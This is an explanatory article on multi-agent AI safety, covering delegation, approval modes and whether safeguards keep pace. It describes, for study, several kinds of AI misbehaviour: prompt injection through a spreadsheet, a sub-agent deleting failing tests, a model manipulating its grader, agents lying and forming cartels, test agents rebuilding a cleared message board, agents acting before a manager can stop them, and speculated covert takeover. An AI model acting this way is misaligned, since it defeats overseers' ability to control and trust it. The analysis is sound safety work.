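# Safety of multi-agent AI systems that delegate subtasks and use tools without approval

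## What delegating agents are and how they act without approval

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, the software carries it out, and the model sees the result and chooses the next one. A language model on its own only produces text, but the loop lets it edit files, run programs, search the web, send messages and spend money. Since 2025 the leading commercial agents have also been able to start other agents and give them parts of a job. Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the largest AI developers, both sell such agents, mainly for programming (Claude Code and Codex). Both let users decide how many of an agent's actions need a person's approval, and at some settings almost none do.

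The safety question is whether safeguards (measures that prevent, detect or limit harmful actions by an agent) are keeping up with what these systems can do on their own. Answering it requires knowing where in these systems a safeguard can be placed. Suppose the owner of a small company asks an agent to put new prices on the company's website and email customers about them.

### The loop and the tool call

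The software around the model, called the harness, supplies its instructions, tools, memory and permissions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's harness works. The harness first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of the available tools, a description of the folder the agent is working in, and the user's message. If the model responds with a tool call, the harness runs the tool, adds the output to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model gives a final answer instead of a tool call.

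A tool call is a structured request to run software, containing a tool's name and the details the tool needs. A call to send the company's email might look like this: `{"name": "send_email", "arguments": {"list": "customers", "subject": "New prices"}}`. The email is sent only when the harness executes the request, so a check on a particular action can go between the request and its execution. If the check rejects the call, the model receives the rejection as the tool's result and, according to Anthropic, typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed.

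Loops can be short, as in Anthropic's worked example, where an agent repairs failing software in four turns. It runs the tests, reads two files, edits one and runs the tests again, then reports. But Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it hands control back, and the prompt grows with each call. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Near that limit, the harness replaces older material with a summary, which can omit an instruction from early in the conversation.

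### Handing over a subtask

To allow delegation, the harness adds a tool that starts another agent. The agent that divides the task is the orchestrator, and the agent it starts is a sub-agent. The orchestrator uses this tool much as it uses a web search, sending text and later receiving text back. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) argues that delegation assigns authority and responsibility as well as dividing work, and so raises the question of who is accountable for the outcome.

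In the example, the orchestrator first makes a plan to change the price pages, collect the customers' addresses, and write and send the email. The harness could show the owner this plan and wait for approval (point 1). The orchestrator then writes a task message for each sub-agent, which the owner could also read before the sub-agent starts (point 2).

A sub-agent knows surprisingly little when it begins. In Claude Code, as Anthropic documents it, an ordinary sub-agent gets its own instructions, the task message and usually the project's standing instruction files. It does not see the earlier conversation or the files the orchestrator has already read. If the owner mentioned in passing that wholesale customers have a separate price list, the sub-agent writing the email will know only if the orchestrator put it in the task message. (Claude Code can also start a "fork", a sub-agent that inherits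 the whole conversation.)

By default, a sub-agent inherits the orchestrator's permissions and most of its tools, but not its knowledge. A user can give the sub-agent a shorter list of tools, which is a simple form of least privilege, the principle that each agent should have only the access its subtask needs.

The sub-agents then run their own loops. The first opens the customer spreadsheet and extracts the addresses (point 3). The second edits the price pages (point 4) and publishes them (point 5). Each sends the orchestrator only a final report, and the steps behind it stay in the sub-agent's own record. Unless the owner checks the address list in the first report (point 6), the orchestrator treats it as correct. It then passes the list to the third sub-agent, which writes the email and sends it (point 7).

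These points differ in how serious a mistake would be. Tomašev and colleagues classify tasks partly by reversibility, and one of their examples of an irreversible act is sending an external email. Someone can correct a wrong price on a web page, but can't retract one already emailed to four thousand people.

By default, Claude Code lets up to 20 sub-agents run at once and lets them start their own, down to three layers below the main conversation, with no limit on the total over a session. OpenAI's *Subagents* documentation for Codex lists lower defaults of six open agents at a time and a single layer. OpenAI warns there that deeper nesting can turn a broad instruction into repeated rounds of new agents. Users can also cap spending, and Anthropic's cap includes what sub-agents spend.

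In Claude Code, a sub-agent treats messages from the agent that launched it as ordinary instructions. No message from any agent counts as a person's approval, so an orchestrator cannot consent on the owner's behalf.

### Peers, and agents with different owners

The company's three sub-agents exist for one job and report to one orchestrator. Tomašev and colleagues call this hierarchical delegation and contrast it with delegation between peers. The company might instead keep a website agent, a records agent and a marketing agent running all year, each with its own memory and duties. The marketing agent would request addresses directly from the records agent. No agent would be responsible for the whole job, so there might be no overall plan for the owner to read.

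In "agent teams", a feature of Anthropic's commercial product Claude Code, one session starts and supervises the others, but the teammates message each other directly and can share a task list. Ordinary sub-agents mostly just return a result to their caller.

Agents that belong to different people can also meet online. A customer's purchasing agent might read the company's email, compare the new prices with a competitor's and write back to negotiate. The owner can inspect and stop the company's agents but not the customer's. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, sorts multi-agent systems by who governs them: one organisation governs every agent, several organisations share an environment under agreed rules, or the agents meet in the open with no central authority. Under the department's definition, agents form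 a multi-agent system as soon as they coordinate with each other or adapt to each other's behaviour, which can happen by accident when two agents with separate tasks work in the same environment.

### What can go wrong inside a loop

Some failures are plain misunderstandings, such as the missing wholesale price list. Two others have names of their own.

In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material an agent reads in order to redirect it. This is possible because tool results enter the same running text as the owner's request, and the model works out its next action from all of that text. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) lists retrieved documents, tool outputs and messages from sub-agents among the untrusted material there. In the example, someone could have typed an instruction into the "comments" column of the customer spreadsheet. The first sub-agent reads it and may pass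 it on in its report. Muruaga argues that what the instruction can then do depends on the access of whichever agent acts on it. An agent that cannot send messages out, for example, cannot leak the customer list. Claude Code puts a header on sub-agents' reports stating that any instructions or claims of approval inside carry no authority from the user. It also scans the reports for text that imitates its own system messages, but the scan does not assess whether the content is malicious.

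Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend, and it can happen without an attacker. For example, if the orchestrator tells the second sub-agent that the job is done when the website's automatic tests pass, the sub-agent could delete the failing test instead of fixing the page, and its report that all tests pass would still be true. Reward hacking is one form of misalignment, in which a model pursues ends or uses means that its developers or users did not want.

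### Who approves an action

OpenAI distinguishes two controls on an agent's tool calls, the sandbox and the approval policy. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment meant to keep an agent's actions from reaching other systems. It sets what the agent can technically do, such as which folders it can write to and whether it can reach the network. The approval policy sets when the agent has to ask first. In Codex, Bolin explains, the sandbox applies to the shell tool that Codex itself provides, while tools from outside suppliers have to enforce their own limits. If the company's mailing service is an outside tool, the sandbox does not address point 7.

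Approval policies run from a question before nearly every action to no questions at all.

The strictest approach requires a human to approve each action. In Claude Code's manual mode, only reads run without asking, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. The owner sees each proposed edit or command and the name of the sub-agent that requested it. No other setting gives a fuller view, but the owner sees only one action at a time. If the owner grants permission for the rest of the session, Claude Code applies it to every agent in the session, not just the one that asked.

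Approval can also cover the plan alone. The agent explores, writes a plan and makes no edits until the owner approves it. The owner can see how the whole job fits together, but only as the agent intends to do it. When approving the plan, the owner also chooses whether to approve each later edit or leave the edits to an automated check.

The third option is that automated check, in which a separate model, instead of a person, allows or blocks tool calls before they run. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's version, auto mode, skips most reads and most edits inside the working folder and reviews nearly everything else. When Claude Code itself sends the request, the reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the tool results, so hidden text in a file cannot reach it directly. For delegated work, it checks the task message before a sub-agent starts, then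 each action that needs review, and finally the sub-agent's work and report before the orchestrator reads them. A flagged report still reaches the orchestrator, with a warning at the top. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the person for approval, if there is one. In an unattended run, the blocked action does not happen and the agent continues. The owner mostly sees refusals, in a list of recently blocked actions.

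In OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the main agent works freely inside its sandbox, and a second agent decides whether to approve its requests to go beyond it. OpenAI says it separates the two because the main agent is under pressure to finish the task, and so to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle.

The last option is to run agents without checks. Anthropic calls this bypassing permissions and recommends it only inside isolated containers and virtual machines. A few actions, such as deleting critical system folders, still prompt the user or fail, as does anything the user has written a rule against. Codex's equivalent, full access, removes the sandbox as well as the prompts. The owner can watch the agents' activity live or read the saved records later. Claude Code deletes sub-agents' records after 30 days by default. The chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts, is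 only partly visible. Codex's records contain a readable summary of it and an encrypted version.

The table shows who makes each decision in the example under Claude Code's settings, assuming the files are in the project folder and there are no extra rules. The plan column assumes that the owner approves the plan and nobody checks anything afterwards.

| Point in the job | Every action approved | Plan approved | Automated review | No checks |
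|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Overall plan | Nobody | Owner | Nobody | Nobody |
| 2. Task messages to sub-agents | Nobody | Nobody | Reviewing model | Nobody |
| 3. Reading the customer spreadsheet | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| 4. Editing the price pages | Owner | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| 5. Publishing the pages | Owner | Nobody | Reviewing model | Nobody |
| 6. Accepting a sub-agent's report | Nobody | Nobody | Reviewing model | Nobody |
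| 7. Sending the email | Owner | Nobody | Reviewing model | Nobody |

In every column, the agents can open the spreadsheet of customers' details without asking the owner. Even under the strictest setting, they don't ask the owner about what they tell each other (points 2 and 6), although the automated reviewer does look at it.

The approval mode a user chooses for the main agent, perhaps to avoid repeated prompts, can also apply to sub-agents created later. When the main conversation runs in auto mode or with checks bypassed, Claude Code puts every sub-agent in the same mode, whatever the sub-agent's own settings. Codex likewise reapplies the parent agent's current permission settings each time it starts a sub-agent.

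### From self-prompting programs to built-in delegation

*On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) traces the agent loop to ReAct, a method that had a model alternate between a thought, an action and an observation, and that later developers used as a blueprint. In the spring of 2023, a free program called AutoGPT brought the idea to a wide audience. The user typed in a goal, and the program kept prompting the model with its own previous output.

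Early builders had to connect each tool to each agent by hand. In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a common format that lets any agent find and call an outside tool. OpenAI's Codex now uses it as well. Coding agents followed in 2025, with Claude Code in February and the command-line version of Codex in April. Coding suited agents because they can run a test suite and learn within seconds whether their last step worked.

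Claude Code gained sub-agents later that year. Anthropic at first described them as "pre-configured AI personalities" that the main agent could hand tasks to. OpenAI made sub-agents generally available in Codex on 16 March 2026. In *Use subagents and custom agents in Codex*, the software developer Willison wrote that they were very similar to Claude Code's and that coding agents now widely supported sub-agents.

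At that stage Codex started sub-agents only when a user explicitly asked. By July it could start them without being asked in one setting, the "Ultra" mode of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Vaughan (2026) reports in *The Responses API Multi-Agent Beta* that this mode starts sub-agents as part of its ordinary reasoning and uses roughly two to three times the usual amount of text.

Approval requirements loosened over the same months. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced automated review as an optional preview, a "middle path" between constant prompts and no checks. On 14 August 2026, it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans, as Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) had announced a week earlier. An October update to that announcement extended the default beyond programming, to most Claude apps on those plans. New users who keep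 the default settings now start in the table's fourth column.

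## The argument that safeguards fall behind, and the replies to it

With people approving fewer actions one at a time, more depends on the other safeguards, and several groups of researchers argue that these are losing ground. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, made much of the argument while systems of advanced agents were still rare. Their report has more than forty authors, who do not necessarily endorse every claim in it, and comes from the Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on cooperation among AI systems. With what later writers have added, the argument has five premises:

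1. Delegation multiplies agents' actions faster than people can pay attention to them.
2. Evidence that one agent is safe does not show that a group of such agents is safe.
3. Copies of one model tend to fail together.
4. Competition rewards companies that remove checks.
5. Developers fit safeguards to the previous generation of agents.

If all five premises hold, safeguards will cover less and less of what can go wrong as agents become more capable and delegate more. The premises are independent, so one can be false even if the others are true. The premise about attention, for instance, does not apply to a safeguard that needs no human attention.

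### More actions than anyone can read

Hammond and colleagues cite a precedent from the stock market. On 6 May 2010, US shares lost roughly $1 trillion in 15 minutes while automated traders reacted to one another. Later studies concluded that these programs contributed to the crash but did not cause it. Competition had made the programs far faster than their human overseers, who had little time to step in. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources calls the equivalent problem with agents "oversight saturation". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that approving each action becomes impossible as agents' chains of action grow longer.

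If an orchestrator starts five sub-agents and each of those starts five more, there are 31 agents, including the orchestrator. If each makes 40 tool calls, a person who spends 15 seconds reviewing each of the 1,240 calls needs five hours and ten minutes without a break. The agents might finish in 20 minutes if each call takes ten seconds and the three levels work one after another. One more level, which Claude Code allows by default, brings the total to 156 agents and 26 hours of review.

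A sceptic could answer that delegation mostly divides work rather than adding to it, since a single agent might also make 1,240 calls to do the same job. That is partly right, and it means actions per hour matter more than actions per job. The single agent would need nearly three and a half hours, so a reviewer would fall behind only gradually. With 31 agents, the reviewer still has almost all the calls left to read when the job is done.

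A better reply is that people don't have to review every call. The Singapore document recommends reserving human decisions for specified points, chosen by an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. If one call in twenty goes to a person, the 1,240 calls become 62 and the five hours become about 16 minutes. But this cuts the work by a fixed factor of 20, while each new level of sub-agents multiplies it by about five. With two more levels there are 781 agents, and reviewing one call in twenty takes six and a half hours. To keep review time from growing, the share of calls sent to people has to shrink with each level, which makes it more important to select the right ones.

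A guard that asks for approval more often may protect less, because the reviewer tires. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard that interrupts the reviewer five times with one that has already asked for hundreds of approvals when a malicious action comes up. In the second case, the tired reviewer approves the action. The result comes from modelling, and the paper includes no study of human reviewers. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes the same "approval fatigue" and attributes part of it to design, because developers mostly measure an agent's success by speed, accuracy and throughput, and treat oversight as a separate matter.

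Having enough time doesn't guarantee a good decision either. Hammond and colleagues recall an automated US missile defence system that shot down a British plane in 2003, killing both people on board. The operators had one minute to override the system but didn't, because they trusted it.

### Safe agents, unsafe groups

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) states the premise about groups, that agents which are each safe may not be safe together. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) likewise holds that a system can behave badly even when its parts behave well. The reason is that testing an agent alone leaves out situations that other agents create.

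Hammond and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment in which GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles and answered factual questions about them after each rewrite. Its score fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite, a loss of roughly 6% at each step, which might well seem tolerable in a test of one rewrite. Rewriting news for teenagers or as humour changes a text more than passing on a report does, so the experiment is a poor guide to how fast sub-agents' reports degrade. Hammond and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Jones and colleagues, which combined a capable model that had strict safeguards with a weaker model that lacked them. Either model alone produced vulnerable code in under 3% of attempts, but the two together did so in 43%.

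In August 2026 Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, reached the same view from three real incidents. Anderson drew four lessons: safety often fails to carry over from agents to groups, misalignment may affect many copies at once, groups acting without permission will tend towards more ambitious goals, and training agents to cooperate is hard to reconcile with preventing both collusion and conflict. Anderson and Hammond both work at the Cooperative AI Foundation, so the best-known statements of the argument are less independent of each other than they appear.

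### How agents that accept correction can form a group that does not

An agent is corrigible if it lets authorised people correct it or shut it down. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes corrigibility from submissiveness, since a submissive agent would also follow malicious instructions. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) prove that corrigible agents can form a group that is not corrigible.

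In the off-switch game, a model by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), an agent is unsure how much a person would value some action. It can act at once, wait for the person to decide, or switch itself off, and it picks the option with the highest expected value. Waiting is useful because the person may stop a harmful action, but the person may also block a good one by mistake.

Suppose the agent's estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and β measures how error-prone the person is. Agrawal and colleagues show that the agent defers to the person as long as μ lies between −σ²/2β and σ²/2β. A confident agent with an unreliable overseer is therefore less likely to defer, because this range shrinks as σ falls or β rises. If σ and β both equal 1, the agent defers when μ is within 0.5 of zero.

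In their example, two agents each control one advertising campaign, and a marketing manager can stop either. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48. Both σ and β equal 1. If both campaigns run, the firm splits its budget 40/60, so the joint value is 0.4 times the value of campaign 1 plus 0.6 times the value of campaign 2. "Acting" means launching a campaign without giving the manager a chance to stop it. Each cell below gives the payoff agent 1 expects, then the one agent 2 expects.

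| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 switches off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

With agent 2 switched off, agent 1 expects 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from acting, so it waits. The same holds for agent 2, so each is corrigible alone. If both are waiting, agent 1 can raise its expected payoff from 0.39 to 0.41 by acting. Agent 2 then expects 0.10 from acting and 0.03 from waiting, so it acts too. Agent 1 now expects −0.10 from acting and −0.18 from waiting, so it keeps acting. The only stable outcome is that both act. An agent that waits leaves the manager free to run only the other campaign, which the waiting agent expects to lose money. Yet by their own estimates, both agents would be better off if both waited.

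The result depends on how the payoffs combine. If the joint value is the sum of the two campaigns' values, agents that are corrigible alone are also corrigible together, however many there are. Otherwise, each agent's choice depends on how much value its action adds to the other's. Here agent 1's action adds 0.4 times the difference between the two campaigns' values. The agent expects this added value to be 0.384, with a variance of 0.32. By the rule above, it would wait only if the expected added value were at most 0.16, so it acts. Small departures from a simple sum can be enough to change an agent's choice. An agent that expects 0.4 from its own action waits when alone because the limit is 0.5, but it acts if a fixed bonus of 0.15 for both acting raises the expected value to 0.55.

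It is less clear how well this applies to real systems. The two agents choose at the same moment, cannot communicate, know each other's beliefs and never revise their own. An orchestrator and its sub-agents work in sequence and exchange messages, which Agrawal and colleagues think could make matters better or worse. The manager is also unreliable, approving a campaign worth 0.48 only about 62% of the time. If the agents knew every value for certain and the manager never erred, waiting would never be worse than acting.

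Most importantly, the agents in the model can override the manager. A harness that blocks every tool call until a person approves it prevents this. The theorem is therefore relevant to safeguards that rely on an agent's willingness to wait, but much less so to approvals that other software enforces.

The definition of an incorrigible group is also strict. An earlier version of the paper by Agrawal and colleagues describes two countries' cyber-defence agents, which earn 6 each if both wait and 3 each if both act. Both outcomes are stable, and the group counts as incorrigible because the worse one could happen.

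Other papers on the same problem reach different results. Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, had already modelled two agents that can always ask a human for supervision, and worked out what an agent must believe about the game and the human's rationality to stay corrigible against an adversary. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) offers a design meant to guarantee that any sub-agents an agent builds will also respect shutdown commands. But *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* shows that slight changes to a related model, such as repeating the game or making human feedback costly, can make a corrigible agent incorrigible. This is a reason for caution about proofs of both safety and danger. Agrawal and colleagues do establish that checking each agent's corrigibility separately cannot be enough in general.

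### Copies that fail together

Few companies can afford to build a leading model, and Hammond and colleagues expect many agents to run on a small number of similar models. Those agents would share biases, security weaknesses and ways of failing. Reid and colleagues call the result "monoculture collapse".

Suppose each of the 31 agents has a 0.1% chance of doing something harmful during the job (an invented figure). If their failures are independent, the chance of at least one harmful act is about 3% (1 − 0.999³¹), roughly thirty times the risk from one agent. When harm does occur, it is nearly always by a single agent. If their failures are perfectly correlated, the chance of any harm stays at 0.1%, or about one job in a thousand, but all 31 agents fail together in that job.

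The average number of harmful acts is the same whether or not failures are correlated, so correlation is bad only for some kinds of harm. If one agent can do the damage alone, say by emailing the wrong prices to every customer, correlated failures are preferable because they spoil fewer jobs. They are much worse when safety depends on one agent catching another's mistake, or when it takes many agents to cause the harm. Suppose a reviewing agent normally misses one harmful act in ten. At the 0.1% failure rate, one harmful act per 10,000 agents gets through. If the reviewer fails whenever the agent does, one per 1,000 gets through, the same as with no review.

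Anderson describes two ways many copies of a model might become harmful at the same time. Agents can pass a harmful idea or habit to each other, or something in an environment they share, such as a company's codebase, can trigger the change in all of them. Neither requires a model with a hidden plan. *When Models Identify as a Swarm* speculates that messages between copies of a model could lead each copy to see itself as part of a group and so send more messages of the same sort. The evidence so far on spread between agents is reassuring. Anderson cites a 2026 study by Papadopoulos and colleagues that found the risk easy to mitigate, but suspects that experimenters may struggle to reproduce the ideas that would spread in practice. A later section covers measurements of conformity between agents, which are also relevant here.

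### Competition, and safeguards for older agents

Hammond and colleagues predict that agents acting on their own will have a competitive advantage over systems that keep a human in the loop. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) gives a commercial reason: oversight can be costly and can undermine the agents' main selling point, their ability to work without supervision.

The loosening of approval rules during 2026 fits the prediction that competition removes checks, but it can also be interpreted in other ways. When Anthropic made automated review the default, it removed a check for people who had been approving each action but added one for people who had been bypassing checks altogether. Hammond and colleagues also predict, more specifically, that companies will build infrastructure that makes agents more useful, such as communication protocols, and underinvest in monitoring and incident reporting.

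In February 2025, Hammond and colleagues criticized developers for testing AI systems in isolation and for designing security tests around malicious human users, when the danger might be another agent. Eighteen months later, Anderson found little change. Apart from some basic tests that Anthropic reported for its Opus 5 model, the only multi-agent evaluation in developers' published safety documentation was Vending Bench Arena, in which agents run competing businesses.

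Anderson also worries about the written arguments that developers use to justify releasing a model. Some rest on evidence that current models do not pursue a consistent hidden goal across situations. That evidence has little bearing on misalignment that arises in one situation and affects every copy of the model there. Anderson finds the assessments of present risk in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report broadly reasonable, but expects many of its arguments to fail as capabilities increase.

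Safeguards can lag without falling further behind, though. If they always arrive six months late, the gap widens only if agents gain more ability in each six months than in the last, or if each delay does more damage.

### Do unauthorised groups become more ambitious?

The most speculative of Anderson's lessons would make all of this more serious. It holds that groups of agents acting without permission will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents they formed from, for three reasons:

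- An agent with an ambitious goal needs more computing power, skill and access than it has, so it is more likely to get stuck alone and to recruit others.
- If agents in a group occasionally pick up new goals, the ambitious goals give them more reason to seek influence, so those goals spread.
- When developers break up such groups, on purpose or by accident, the ones that survive will be those with the most persistent goals.

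Anderson says the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, gives the argument mixed support. OpenAI's test agents seem to have sought each other out mainly after getting stuck. OpenAI cleared their message board without noticing what it was, and the agents eventually rebuilt it. But they kept to the modest aim of getting the answers to their test. OpenAI had also disabled its monitoring for those tests and used models with weakened refusals, so ordinary deployments may differ.

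The reasoning also has gaps. Suppose one agent in a thousand has an ambitious goal of its own and is ten times as likely as the rest to recruit others. Ambitious agents would then start about 1% of unauthorised groups, ten times their share of the population, as Anderson predicts. But the other 99% would still begin with something mundane, such as an impossible test. An agent can also be persistent without being ambitious, since training could make it extremely persistent in pursuing a test score.

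Others take stronger positions than Anderson on both sides. In a passage quoted by the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money and by Platformer, the researcher Ajeya Cotra expects that within six months leading agents will probably be able to set up a lasting covert operation inside an AI company. Cotra also finds it plausible that this could grow into a takeover as the agents recruit newer and more capable models. The podcaster Patel writes of "secret AI civilizations" at OpenAI that re-emerged after being wiped out. Newport, in *Are We at War with AI Agent "Civilizations"?*, objects to such language as inflammatory.

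### The replies

Perhaps the best reason for optimism is that safeguards can use the same models as the agents. An automated reviewer improves as models improve, and it needs no human attention. A developer can run one reviewer for each agent, so reviewing 1,240 calls takes about as long as reviewing 40. Many harmful projects also need several steps, and the reviewer can catch the project at any of them. If it catches only half of the harmful steps, and its misses are independent, a ten-step project gets past it about once in a thousand attempts. Hammond and colleagues themselves note that developers might build groups of agents that are more robust than any single agent, with some agents watching for threats.

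This reply again depends on the reviewer being independent of the agent. If the two share a blind spot, the reviewer may miss the errors in all ten steps for the same reason, which is why Anderson wants monitors to be different models from the agents, ideally from a different family. Hammond and colleagues add that oversight schemes of this type fail if the overseer and the agent collude. In their test of whether an agent would attack its overseer, a small model they had trained on documents about manipulating AI systems tried to manipulate its grader in 4% of cases when told that another model would score its work, and never when told that a human would. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) raises the problem, still unsolved in general, of how a less capable supervisor can oversee a more capable system. This matters most if companies give the work to their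 best model and the reviewing to a cheaper one. Tests of actual reviewers, described later, give a better idea of how well this reply holds up.

Newer models may also behave better. If the chance of a harmful act falls from 0.1% to 0.01% per agent, a company can run about 310 agents at the same 3% risk. Developers can sometimes trace bad behaviour to its source and remove it. Anderson reports that Anthropic's Claude models lied, formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals in Vending Bench Arena, and that Anthropic attributed this partly to training meant to help the models resist hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left out that training for Opus 4.8.

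The same case shows the difficulty, since the training had a purpose. Anderson's lesson about cooperation applies here. Agents trained to work under an orchestrator may defer too readily to other agents, which OpenAI believes played an important part in the Hugging Face attack. Agents trained to stick to their own goals may resist correction or come into conflict with each other. Hammond and colleagues object more generally that even agents that faithfully serve their owners can produce disastrous outcomes together, for instance when the owners' interests clash. Improving each agent's behaviour lowers the risk, but single-agent tests cannot measure by how much.

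The third reply is to limit what an agent is able to do, which does not depend on the agent behaving well or a reviewer judging well. An agent without access to a payment system cannot spend money through it, however capable or misguided it is. The operator decides which systems to connect and can add them gradually. The Singapore document proposes that agents earn independence through a record of reliability, and Reid and colleagues recommend testing in stages that slowly increase the possible harm. Hammond and colleagues list resource limits, isolation and automatic pauses like the circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too far. Regulators can impose such pauses on every competitor at once, which would also address the premise about competition.

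But access is most of what makes an agent useful, so every restriction makes the agent less useful. Limiting each agent also does not ensure that the group is limited. In the small company's pricing job, one sub-agent can read the customer list but not send email, and another can send email but not open the list. If the orchestrator passes the addresses from the first to the second, together they can email the customers, which neither could do alone. The reply works best where one organisation controls every agent, as Reid and colleagues assume, because a company cannot withhold access from agents that belong to somebody else.

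### What would count as evidence

Whether safeguards are falling behind depends on the relative size of two speeds, and theory doesn't supply either one. The calculations above show how risk grows under given assumptions, but the 0.1% failure rate, the strength of the correlation and the share of calls that need a person have to be measured. Models such as the off-switch game also can't show how often real agents face the choices they describe. The table lists observations that would help test each premise.

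| Premise | Would support it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Actions outrun attention | Reviewers miss a larger share of harmful actions as agents multiply | Reviewers who see a small selection of actions still catch most harm when delegation deepens |
| Safety does not carry over to groups | Agents that pass tests alone misbehave more often together | Single-agent tests predict how groups behave across many arrangements |
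| Copies fail together | One trigger produces the same failure in many agents and in their reviewer | Failures are scattered, and a reviewer built on the same model catches most of them |
| Competition removes checks | Developers drop effective checks to keep up with faster rivals | Customers prefer better-checked agents, or developers restore checks after incidents |
| Safeguards fit older agents | New models defeat safeguards that held for earlier ones, and repairs take longer each time | Developers adapt safeguards before release, and outside testers find fewer weaknesses each time |

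Some of these observations are hard to make. To be 95% confident that a failure rate is below 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 independent trials without a failure. Running 3,000 copies of an agent in the same test environment may not provide that many independent trials. If a feature of the environment triggers the failure, the runs together are closer to one trial.

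## Experiments on what teams of agents can do

The faster agents improve, the faster safeguards need to improve. A team of agents might accomplish more than last year's single agent because the model is stronger, because the team uses more computation, or because dividing the work is more effective. Only the last of these gains is due to delegation itself. Tests of a single agent reveal most of what a team can do if stronger models explain most of the improvement, but much less if the way the work is organised explains it.

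To measure the effect of organisation, an experimenter has to give the team and the single agent the same model and the same number of tokens, the short pieces of text developers use to measure and price a model's work. Suppose one agent completes a task 30% of the time and a team of four completes it 70% of the time. Four agents that never communicated would produce at least one success in 76% of attempts (1 − 0.7⁴), assuming their failures are independent and a test can identify the right answer. The team therefore does slightly worse than four unconnected agents on the same budget, even though it succeeds more than twice as often as one agent.

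### Teams and single agents on similar budgets

Researchers at Google and MIT ran a broad comparison of this kind. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, keeping the prompts and tools the same. They compared a single agent with four types of team, for a total of 260 combinations of model, task set and structure:

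- Independent agents work separately, and a final step joins their answers without comparing them.
- In an orchestrated team, one agent assigns the work and checks the results.
- Peers debate in rounds until they reach a consensus.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator, but its other agents can also message each other.

Orchestrated teams most closely resemble the sub-agents in Claude Code and Codex. The table shows the share of tasks they completed, averaged over the models.

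| Tasks | Single agent | Orchestrated team | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | 31.9% | +0.2% |
| Office work with 16 tools | 62.9% | 62.1% | −1.2% |
| Fixing faults in real software | 52.2% | 50.6% | −3.1% |
| Command-line jobs | 34.4% | 27.8% | −19.2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | −50.3% |

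Peers did somewhat better than orchestrated teams on the web tasks (9.2% above the single agent) and the office tasks (5.6% above). Across all six task sets and four structures, teams scored 0.3% below the single agent on average.

The financial tasks suit a team because their parts can be done separately. One agent can read the news about a merger while another reads the company's filings and a third looks at its operations, and the orchestrator combines what they find. A single agent working through the same sources tended to run out of steps before covering them all. But in Minecraft, each step depends on the one before. A single agent could make a wall in three steps, by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting. The orchestrated team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory, which every agent could already see, to another, and only the third agent did anything necessary.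 Every type of team did worse than a single agent on the Minecraft tasks, by 39% to 70%.

Kim and colleagues also conclude that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. If so, delegation would become less useful for any given job as models improve. On the software and command-line tasks, the rule held for 15 of 16 combinations of model and task set. But the evidence is weaker than the paper suggests. Under a stricter statistical test, which accounts for there being only six task sets, the relationship between single-agent success and the benefit of more agents is only a tendency and no longer statistically significant. The much less surprising result that teams do well on tasks where single agents do well remains significant. The office tasks also contradict the rule, since peer agents improved on a single agent that already scored 62.9%.

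It is also unclear whether the teams and single agents had equal token budgets. Kim and colleagues write that they matched tokens, at an average of 4,800 per trial, but also that teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent. They may have matched only the tokens spent on reasoning and left out those spent on messages. The larger ratios are also identical to the ratios of turns taken, so they may describe turns instead of tokens. But the paper reports about three times as many successes per token for a single agent as for an orchestrated team, at almost the same success rate, which is impossible if both used the same number of tokens. If the teams did use more, the table overstates how well they perform against a single agent with an equal budget.

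### How errors grow in each structure

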